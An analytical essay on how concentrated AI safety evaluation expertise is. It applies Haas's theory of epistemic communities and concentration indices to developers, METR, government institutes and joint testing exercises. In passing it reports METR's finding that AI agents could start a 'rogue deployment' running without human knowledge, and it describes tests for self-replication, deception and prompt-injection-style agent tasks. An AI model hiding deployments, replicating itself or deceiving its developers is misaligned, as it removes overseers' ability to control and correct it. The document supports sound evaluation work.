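# Concentration of AI evaluation expertise and its effect on independent safety testing

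## What evaluation expertise is, and what an epistemic community is

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run such tests on their own products, and a few outside bodies run others. Governments, customers and the developers themselves use the results to judge how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. Many of the people who can do this work are employed by the developers, and outsiders with the right skills have often had contact with them. How much an outside test adds to a developer's own therefore depends on who has the expertise and how beliefs about risk spread among those people. Peter Haas's account of "epistemic communities", a theory from international relations, deals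 with how beliefs spread among experts and is some thirty years older than the present AI industry.

### From a threat to a reported result

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a survey of the field from the autumn of 2026, distinguishes tests of capability, in areas such as hacking or biology, from tests for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Some evaluators assess a company's safety procedures instead of its model.

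Suppose a tester worries that a person with little training could use a model to break into company networks. The tester first writes down who the attacker is, what he can already do with free tools and a search engine, and which part of the attack a model would make easier. That part might be finding a weakness in unfamiliar software. The tester then builds tasks that simulate it, such as forty practice networks with no internet connection, each holding a file that only a successful intruder can read. Next, the tester decides which version of the model to test, whether to leave its refusals on, what software it may use and how many attempts it gets.

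If the model reads the file in 24 of the 40 networks, that figure means little by itself. More attempts would probably have raised it, and a model that declines every hacking request would score close to zero without being any less able. The tester also has to read the records of the runs, since some failures come from a broken task and some successes from a shortcut that no real network would offer. The tester then has to compare the result with something. One comparison is how many networks novices break into with and without the model's help. Another is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer usually publishes the result in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its tests and safeguards.

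After a high score, the developer may make the model refuse certain requests from the general public and then test it again. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a release decision. The weak step is inferring the real threat from results on practice networks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to be sure that results hold outside the test settings.

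### What a tester needs, and who can supply it

Evaluation expertise has four parts, and money buys them to very different degrees.

Skill is the easiest part of evaluation expertise to hire. It includes writing test tasks, getting a model to perform at its full ability, handling the statistics, and knowing enough virology or network security to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds confident. Few qualified people are available, though. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

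Working knowledge of a particular model is harder to acquire. A tester has to learn how the model responds to different instructions, which tools suit it and where it tends to fail. After release, anyone can learn this by using the model extensively. Before release, the developer's staff have months to use the model, while outsiders have whatever early access the developer allows.

Evaluators can buy the computing power to run a model that anyone can download. A closed model runs only on machines that the developer controls or approves, so even an outsider with a large budget needs permission to run it at length. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that it uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes.

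Private information is the part of evaluation expertise that outsiders cannot get by hiring people. It includes what went into the training data, how the safeguards work, what the company's own tests found and what the model did during internal use. Outsiders get it only if the developer shares it or a law requires disclosure. A tester can work without some of it, but then cannot tell, for example, whether a model did well on a task because it had seen the answer in training.

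The developers' own teams have all four parts, and their work is called internal evaluation. There are also several kinds of outside tester. Non-profits include METR and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms come from consulting and assurance. Accenture, a consulting company, has an agreement to place evaluators inside the developer Anthropic. Academics usually work on methods and on models that are already public. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state. The field uses "independent evaluator" for any person or body outside the developer that tests its models or practices. The term refers only to the evaluator's organisational position, so separate evidence is needed to show that its judgement is also independent.

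### Haas's account of expert influence

Officials who receive an evaluation mostly cannot check it. Political scientists studied the same difficulty in earlier technical fields, and Haas (1992) gave the standard account of it in the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and a notion of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing evidence. They also share a common policy enterprise, which is a set of practices they direct at those problems because they believe this will improve human welfare.

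The combination matters more than any one item. Haas used it to mark such communities off from other groups that press advice on governments:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

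In Haas's scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians who work together on policy may be an epistemic community. Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. He illustrated this with whaling, where the scientists who studied whales behaved differently from both the managers of the industry and the environmental lobby.

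Haas argued that governments listen to epistemic communities because of uncertainty, by which he meant that decision makers lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to foresee what each course of action will do. They need someone to explain how a process works, and neither raw data nor guesses about a rival's intentions help. Often they notice this need only after a crisis or shock. In the confusion that follows, the ordinary guides to political conduct fail too, because leaders who do not understand the problem cannot easily tell who their allies are.

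Experts can then explain causes and effects, show who stands to win or lose, and help draft policies. This may change how a state sees its own interests. Haas recognised that some leaders ask for advice to justify a decision they have already taken, and can blame the experts if it goes wrong. He held that even a community consulted for these reasons may move policy towards goals that nobody in government had planned.

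An epistemic community's ideas enter institutions through its members, who take posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, write background papers for negotiations and brief diplomats. By ruling out some options as unworkable, they shape decisions that others formally make. They also share their beliefs with colleagues abroad through conferences, journals and joint research. Those colleagues advise their own governments, so several states may adopt similar policies without any of them forcing the others. Once a rule exists, organisations tend to keep it out of habit and seldom reconsider it until a new crisis makes them. Haas pointed to Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s extended its tanker safety regulations to offshore rigs.

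### The ozone layer

The best-known application is Haas's own study of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine destroys ozone. This hypothesis was the causal belief, and it was too uncertain for any minister to judge by political instinct. According to the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light occur in the stratosphere, and most computer models of the time included no more than about 150 of them. The models projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead and were very sensitive to their inputs. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent, the projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater.

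In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported unexpectedly large losses of ozone over Antarctica. By then the people who held the causal belief were in positions to act on it. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas described it, places Rowland and Molina at the University of California, others at Harvard, NASA and the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, and Farman at the British Antarctic Survey. It also includes two US State Department officials, Richard Benedick and John Negroponte. In November 1986 the department set out principles for an international agreement. The following year the United Nations Environment Programme held a scientific meeting to compare what the models predicted under different controls, which made the community's standard of evidence central to the negotiation. Governments signed the Montreal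 Protocol, which restricts CFCs, in September 1987.

Haas concluded in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the community affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules, by persuading individuals and by gaining control of channels through which decisions passed. He thought its most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, because that changed the situation for every other government and firm. He drew on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, which are good evidence of how the participants understood events, though people who took part in a success may well overrate their share in it.

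Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, put the companies at the centre of the story. The chemical industry at first tried to discredit the science. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and supported an international cap on the growth of emissions. Many observers suspected that it hoped to capture the market for substitutes, on which it had spent some 70 million dollars in the late 1970s. Falkner focused mostly on the years after the treaty, when governments had to decide how fast to tighten it. That depended on what could replace CFCs, but the negotiating parties never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find out. Governments adopted industry's view of what was feasible. The 1987 treaty left out HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common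 HCFC might prove unacceptable, but officials in North America and Europe were keen to see replacements on the market and largely ignored the warning.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Haas's explanation works well for the harm, which scientists outside the industry established. A few companies held the knowledge of the remedy, and they set the terms of discussion on that subject.

### Objections and repairs

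Haas anticipated the criticism that expert advice may only be a respectable cover for deeper economic interests, since funding, career prospects and the assumptions of their society all shape what experts study. He accepted that some of these influences affect technical advice, but denied that they are the same for all experts or that they are permanent. He expected a scientific consensus to become more accurate over time as rival groups tested their conclusions. His reply depends on there being rival groups that were shaped by different influences.

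Others have criticized the assumptions about access and motive. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň, 2023) collects several of these criticisms. David Toke and Ronald Krebs objected that researchers often assume that experts have access to decision-makers. Krebs added that members may put personal, professional or national interests first, which Haas's criteria leave little room for. Claire Dunlop objected that the criteria are fixed, whereas real communities change their beliefs and standards of evidence over time. Her objection seems hard to answer within the original definition. Haas allowed for intense internal debate, but he expected it to end in a new consensus.

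A group of experts can evidently be influential without agreeing on everything. In the same special issue, Adler (1992) studied American experts on nuclear arms control and found several factions that shared common ground against outside rivals. Their ideas still became the starting point for the treaty that limited anti-ballistic missiles.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that scholars had barely developed the concept since 1992 and had mostly applied it to groups of scientists, one case at a time. In her revision, as Machoň summarised it, a community's influence depends mainly on its internal cohesion. She looked for the sources of cohesion in how the group selects and trains new members, how often members meet face to face, and whether they share a culture. Informal meetings in small groups are particularly important. This makes the theory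 easier to apply, because it is easier to trace who trained whom than what everyone believes. It also means that the qualities that give a group influence could make dissent within it rarer.

### When the experts work for the firms

Haas noted that in the ozone case, atmospheric scientists in industry kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs. He expected shared beliefs in general to outweigh pressure on a member's career. The ozone case shows that this can happen, but not how often, and those scientists had unusual support. The network's leading members worked for universities, public agencies and research institutes, so a company chemist who agreed with them was agreeing with published work that his employer could not suppress.

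The atmosphere they studied was also open to everyone. James Lovelock, who designed the instrument that detected CFCs in the atmosphere, chose to work outside the large scientific institutions. He thought the chemicals were harmless, while Molina and Rowland, working elsewhere, reached the opposite conclusion. None of them needed a manufacturer's permission to study the atmosphere. An unreleased AI model is more like the CFC substitutes in DuPont's laboratories, because the company developing it decides who may examine it and for how long.

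This makes it harder to apply Haas's distinction between a community of experts and an interest group. He proposed telling them apart by how people behave when the evidence turns against them, but outsiders can only judge this from evidence they can see. Standards of validity raise a similar problem. In Haas's theory, the community sets these standards itself, and he doubted that non-members could identify or evaluate them. If some members work for the firms whose products are being tested, a company's interests can influence what counts as a good experiment, even if nobody misreports a result.

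The employees may still be right. They know the models best, and a community that excluded them would know less. It is an open question whether AI evaluators form an epistemic community in the full sense. Haas set out to explain why experts have influence, and he expressly left aside whether their advice is correct, which is what a government or customer relying on a safety test needs to know. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence that they are correct when they learned from the same people and depend on the same companies for information.

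## Measuring how concentrated the expertise is

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share the same teachers and sources, so people who rely on a safety test want to know how many independent evaluators there are. No single figure measures this. Researchers and journalists have counted what is publicly visible, including the tests that developers cite, research papers, staff and money.

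### Tests cited in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the most direct count. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, about 353 (68 per cent) were internal, meaning that developers ran them on their own models, and about 166 came from elsewhere. The average card cited about seven evaluations, two of them external.

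The 166 are less varied than one would expect from their number, because the same outside evaluators recur across developers. Some of these evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped to test. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs, and the researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance alone.

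Concentration has to be compared with chance because even grants assigned at random are spread unevenly. If a computer randomly assigns 20 grants to 10 funders, one funder will usually end up with four or more. The standard check is to repeat the random assignment thousands of times and count how often the result is at least as concentrated as the real one. If this seldom happens, the real concentration is statistically significant. Significance does not measure how strong the concentration is, because in a large sample even a modest departure from chance is significant.

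A single funder can be very important to one organisation. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI and runs a mathematics benchmark. *Funders*, its donor list, shows five grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. The grants total about $34.6 million, including one of $22.7 million. METR's reliance on any one funder is harder to judge because it names more than a dozen sources of donations but gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the money comes evenly from all of them or mostly from two.

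Undisclosed tests could change the 68 per cent internal share considerably. If developers ran one unreported internal test for every one they reported, the share would be 81 per cent. If outsiders instead ran one unreported test for each reported one, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, it would be about 52 per cent. Undercounting internal tests seems more likely, since a system card has room for only some of a developer's own results.

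The count also gives every test the same weight. A multiple-choice test that a script runs overnight counts as much as a biology trial with human participants. A developer may base its release decision on one outside test and largely ignore twenty internal ones, or the reverse.

### From shares to an effective number

The internal share does not show how the remaining 32 per cent divides among outsiders. Economists describe a whole distribution with the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use when they examine mergers. To calculate it, take each evaluator's share of the tests as a fraction, square it and add up the squares:

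H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares more weight. H is 1 if one evaluator does everything and 1/n if n evaluators have equal shares. The inverse, 1/H, is therefore the number of equal-sized evaluators that would give the same concentration. Economists call it the effective number.

If five evaluators run 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the tests in a field, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.265. The inverse is about 3.8, so the field is as concentrated as one with about 3.8 evaluators running equal shares of the tests.

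The result depends on what counts as a single evaluator. Suppose the two largest organisations in the example use the same set of test questions. Someone worried about errors they would share might treat them as one evaluator with 65 per cent of the work. H then rises to 0.465 and the effective number falls from 3.8 to 2.2. Choosing between the two figures requires knowing where each evaluator got its methods.

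In a system card with the average split, the developer runs 68 per cent of the tests, which alone contributes 0.46 to the index H. If a single outsider ran all the other tests, H would be 0.56 and the effective number 1.8. If a great many outsiders each ran a tiny part, H would be just above 0.46 and the effective number just below 2.2. Adding outside evaluators therefore changes this measure little while the developer runs two thirds of the tests. Cards vary around the average, and a card with no outside tests has an effective number of exactly 1.

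Treating all 353 internal tests as the work of one evaluator would be wrong, because OpenAI's and Google's testers are different people who test different models. The field as a whole has more variety than any one card, at least in who employs the testers.

### Who writes the safety research

Published papers show who supplies many of the ideas behind the tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The universities accounted for 795 of the papers and the companies for 383.

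Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead, most of the companies' lead disappeared, and only Google DeepMind was still ahead of every university. For these comparisons, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

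They also published figures for each institution that cover all research on generative AI, whether or not it concerns safety. Applying the Herfindahl index to those figures gives the following:

| Measure | Companies' share | Google DeepMind's share | Herfindahl index | Effective number of institutions, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30% | 19% | 0.132 | 7.6 |
| Citations | 60% | 35% | 0.168 | 5.9 |

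Research output is thus fairly spread out, but the attention it receives is more concentrated. The data cover only these eleven institutions, which the researchers picked for their prominence, and exclude non-profits such as METR, government institutes and Chinese developers. A single paper can also change the citation counts substantially. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations was accidentally left out of the data, and OpenAI's recorded total for everything else was under 18,000.

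Citations are some evidence of researchers' influence but weak evidence of their skill. Publications can also understate what a company knows. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cited reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If so, its share of published papers could shrink even as its advantage over outsiders grew.

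The companies' influence on the choice of subjects is easier to see. Their safety research concentrates on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Keyword searches suggested that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The university share was almost as low, so corporate employment cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern about existential risk that they believe spread from the companies to academia. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't show that it is correct.

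### Where outsiders do most of the testing

Outsiders do most of the testing for social impacts, although system cards give the impression that they do little testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers alone produced 17, and developers that had tested both their own models and those of other companies produced the other 20.

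The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

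The gap probably overstates third-party evaluators' advantage over developers. A developer's report entered the sample because the company had released a model, whether or not it had tested the model for bias. Most third-party papers entered because they turned up in a search for evaluations of a subject such as bias, and only peer-reviewed ones qualified. Such papers will rarely score zero on their own subject. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, and Reuel and colleagues say they did not judge whether the tests were sound.

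Even with a smaller gap, the study shows that many people outside the developers can test models. They could do so here because the models were already public and a test for biased answers needs no confidential documents. Third parties rarely evaluated the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, about which only the developer has the facts. Developers seldom reported on these conditions either, covering them in only 15 of their 186 reports (about 8 per cent).

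Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR because subjects like biosecurity were outside their scope. Their study and the system card mapping therefore cover largely different kinds of test, so they can both be right. Third-party evaluators also tend to choose well-known models. American models received the most attention, followed by Chinese ones, and less popular models received much less.

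### Staff and money

Apart from government institutes, the outside bodies that test for dangerous capabilities are small. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC (2026). CNBC compared this with leading developers that employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Most of those employees presumably build or sell products, so the fair comparison would be with the developers' evaluation teams, where the gap must be narrower. But METR has few people it can move to testing in a busy month, while a developer can draw engineers from other work.

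METR's income has grown faster than its staff. CNBC reported $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, citing the organisation's latest tax filing. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is about five times the 2024 figure, but it counts promises that donors may pay over several years rather than a single year's contributions.

Large gifts also make any single year's figures a poor guide. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists based at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million, shared between METR and the research institute RAND, for joint work on evaluating frontier models (RAND, 2024). None of these sums includes the free use of models that developers give METR.

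METR's own estimate of what it could spend is a better yardstick. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. The commitments announced in August 2026 were nearly five times that total, while METR's staff had little more than doubled in two and a half years. By then, METR was probably shorter of qualified people than of money.

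Funding varies widely among organizations that work on AI evaluation. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave Apart Research $200,000 to run a six-month task force on manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office.

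Testing costs burden small organisations far more than large ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Five exercises on that scale would use up Apart's whole grant but would be a minor expense for METR.

Advanced hacking tests cost far more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that required unpublished software vulnerabilities. Hackers and governments trade these, and a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with forty practice networks and one such vulnerability in each would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model, or roughly 15 to 30 per cent of METR's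 contributions for 2024.

### Whether talent or a mandate is missing

Many testers believe they are falling behind. Some told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Kevin Werbach, who directs a laboratory on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the network of outside evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

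Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, disagreed about the cause. Andrew Freedman heads the policy non-profit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argued that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, and that the missing element is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They support a bill in Congress that would create licensed independent verification organisations to check whether developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Fathom helped to draft the bill, which is a reason to examine their claim closely.

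The same essay says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, but there can still be considerable talent outside them. An index based on completed tests cannot show how much talent is outside, because a security firm with several hundred skilled testers but no contract to examine an AI model would have a share of zero.

METR's own work gives Freedman and Hadfield some support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information for a risk report it published in spring 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. A small staff could assess four developers once it had access, but it may not be able to do so for every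 major release.

The testers' complaints to Axios also partly support the case for a mandate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He traced the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise notes that outside testing usually happens when a developer agrees to it or pays for it, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. A legal duty to admit evaluators could give them more time and information even if the number of experts stayed the same.

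However, a mandate would not make every kind of expertise available at once. Audit firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is different from getting a model to show its full ability in virology. A law could also increase demand for evaluators much faster than METR has been able to hire. Vals AI grew more quickly, but more specialists can probably test a model on ordinary professional tasks than can test whether it would deceive its developer.

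Some of the shortage is in the science of evaluation. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher who co-led the study of social impacts, told NPR that people had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to systems of several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Developers have this problem too, so an outside evaluator could not solve it by hiring their staff.

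The case for mandatory testing is strongest where another industry already has the skill. Cybersecurity firms already break into networks to test them, and could adapt to testing models fairly quickly if a law gave them clients and access. CNBC could name only a handful of small groups that test for deception and loss of control, and a legal duty to test for these would depend on the same few dozen people for some years.

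## Tracing where a test and its assumptions came from

Whether two evaluators provide independent checks depends partly on where they got their methods. To trace a method, a reader has to examine each part of a published test separately, because its subject, tasks, software and the score at which somebody must act may all have different origins. For example, a government institute can take tasks from a university, run them on another government's software and compare the results with a company's threshold.

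### People who change employer

Beth Barnes worked on safety and forecasting projects at OpenAI for three years and left in the summer of 2022. She told TIME she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. She started ARC Evals alone, within the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The group became independent in December 2023 and renamed itself METR. By March 2024 it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models, and with the British government as it started its own tests.

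Barnes's move meant she could bring OpenAI's techniques to METR, but it is harder to establish which ones she brought. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and she expected to argue for safety practices more effectively from outside. Someone who leaves a company may keep using its techniques but reject its outlook. An employment record therefore shows only that two organisations had the chance to share a method. Finding the same tasks, scoring rules or unusual definitions in both organisations' work would be much better evidence that they did.

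People have also moved from developers into government. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Readers cannot tell from her career which of the institute's tests, if any, resemble OpenAI's.

### Official guidance and shared software

Official documents are easier to trace because they carry dates and often credit their sources. The clearest example involves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing institutes. According to its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement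 and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In early 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about tests that a computer runs and scores. It introduced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI had hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and said that it had built on NIST AI 800-2. The Australian government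 then issued the same guidance to its own evaluators on 24 July, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

NIST had a reason to exaggerate its influence, since in the same announcement it promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. But the other members confirmed that influence in their own text, which makes this one of the better-supported cases of a method spreading between countries. They also changed some of the terms. NIST calls the work of getting a model to show its full ability "performance optimisation", while the network calls it "capability elicitation". The network's guidance gives NIST's phrase beside its own, so a reader can match the two documents.

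Tests also spread, less visibly, through evaluation software. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Singapore's institute uses another, called Moonshot. NAAIMES recommends that new evaluators begin with a survey of public benchmarks, and it notes that both programs come with a significant number already installed. An evaluator with little money will naturally try those first. Whether two evaluators use the same program doesn't determine whether they run the same questions, so a reader also needs the name of the benchmark, the instructions to the model and the scoring method.

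The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, that somebody else has already built. The network refers evaluators to METR's example protocol, among other sources, for tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. It refers them to RAND for studies of how much a model helps a person. It also warns that evaluators who automate scoring may start to favour whatever a machine can score easily, and advises checking a sample of automated scores against human judgement.

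Some tests will always be hard to trace. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible but accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous datasets and successful ways around a model's safeguards. When they do, outsiders can confirm that two institutes tested for the same danger, but not whether they used the same questions.

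### Who did what in the joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, a larger group tested models in several languages and also worked on cybersecurity. The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the multilingual round, in which the institutes examined answers in languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

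The agent exercise shows how much of a new official test can come from old material. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, list the origin of every task in the part that Singapore led, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud:

| Source of the tasks | Leaking information | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
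| AgentHarm | 4 | 28 |
| Agent Safety Bench | 25 | 6 |
| InjecAgent | 25 | – |
| ToolEmu | 25 | – |
| BrowserART | – | 18 |
| AgentDojo (contributed by France) | – | 13 |
| HarmBench | – | 4 |
| New tasks written by Kenya | – | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 79 |

Seven public datasets supplied 148 of the 158 tasks. The institutes adapted many of them, for example by changing a request for instructions into a request to perform the action. They also wrote simulated tools, so that an agent told to send money could not send any. They then translated the tasks from English into eight languages. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot with two models acting as agents. Two other models judged the results, and people checked the judgements.

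Britain led the cybersecurity part, which used two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting the institutes varied. With the standard instructions, one model solved about 68 per cent of the Intercode tasks and 11 per cent of the Cybench tasks, while the other solved 57 and 8 per cent. An institute that used only one benchmark would have formed a very different impression of either model depending on which one it used.

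A test that borrows tasks can inherit their defects. Seah and colleagues had a model scan the records of the Intercode runs for problems the agent had not caused. The model flagged failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some tasks were probably hard because the test environment lacked something they required.

A list of the ten members doesn't show who controlled these tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to code what each institute did in each exercise. It separates authority over the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over content, such as the tasks and translations. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises,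 and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the exercise on agents.

There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya's role did grow, from annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. National income cannot explain this division of work, since Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues say the documents do not show whether either country chose its role.

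The division may have affected quality. The models used as judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice a bad judgement in these languages had the least say over the test. The records do not show that this caused the errors.

The agent exercise was mainly the work of two teams, with contributions from seven others, so its report shouldn't count as nine independent confirmations.

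### System cards and expert reports

Similar headings in two developers' system cards are weak evidence that one company copied the other. Both may have taken the heading from a third document. For example, fifteen companies gave the US government the same voluntary commitments in 2023, which included testing for particular dangers, so two of them may discuss the same danger in their cards because both had committed to test for it. Copying would be more plausible if a later card reproduced an earlier card's unusual definition or cut-off score.

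Expert reports spread methods differently, since they mostly collect existing tests and seldom introduce new ones. The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition Yoshua Bengio chaired, and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, bring such work to officials who would never read the original papers. If both cite the same experiment, an official may count it as two confirmations. A reader can avoid this mistake by following the footnotes back and counting the experiments.

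### One danger, from a test to an official text

People who adopt these tests usually also adopt the beliefs that severe harm comes through identifiable dangerous capabilities and that tests can reveal those capabilities before release. Evaluators commonly add that crossing a capability threshold should trigger safeguards. Test results can bear on the first two beliefs, but they cannot confirm or refute the third, because it is about what companies ought to do.

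Self-replication is a useful example to trace because METR started with it. Its researchers asked whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to make more copies of itself across the internet. Barnes told TIME that METR worked on autonomy because it was particularly worried about a system that nobody could simply switch off, and because testing for autonomy needed less specialised knowledge than testing in biology. The make-up of a small team therefore helped determine which danger was tested first.

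METR gave the models every advantage it could, including the best instructions it could find, useful tools and extra training on relevant tasks. If a model still came nowhere near replicating itself, METR was fairly confident that the model could not do so after release, even if it became slightly more capable. Barnes expected this confidence to shrink as models improved.

The same danger then appeared in an official text and later in Anthropic's policy. According to TIME, the companies' 2023 commitments, the first of them made in July, included checking whether new models could copy themselves. The commitments set no score for this test and no consequence for a model that did well. Anthropic added both in September 2023, when it adopted a policy that required it to strengthen its safeguards if a model showed early signs of self-replication, defined as success on half of a set of tasks. At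 the Bletchley summit in November, 29 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed in general terms that developers should ensure their systems are safe, partly through testing.

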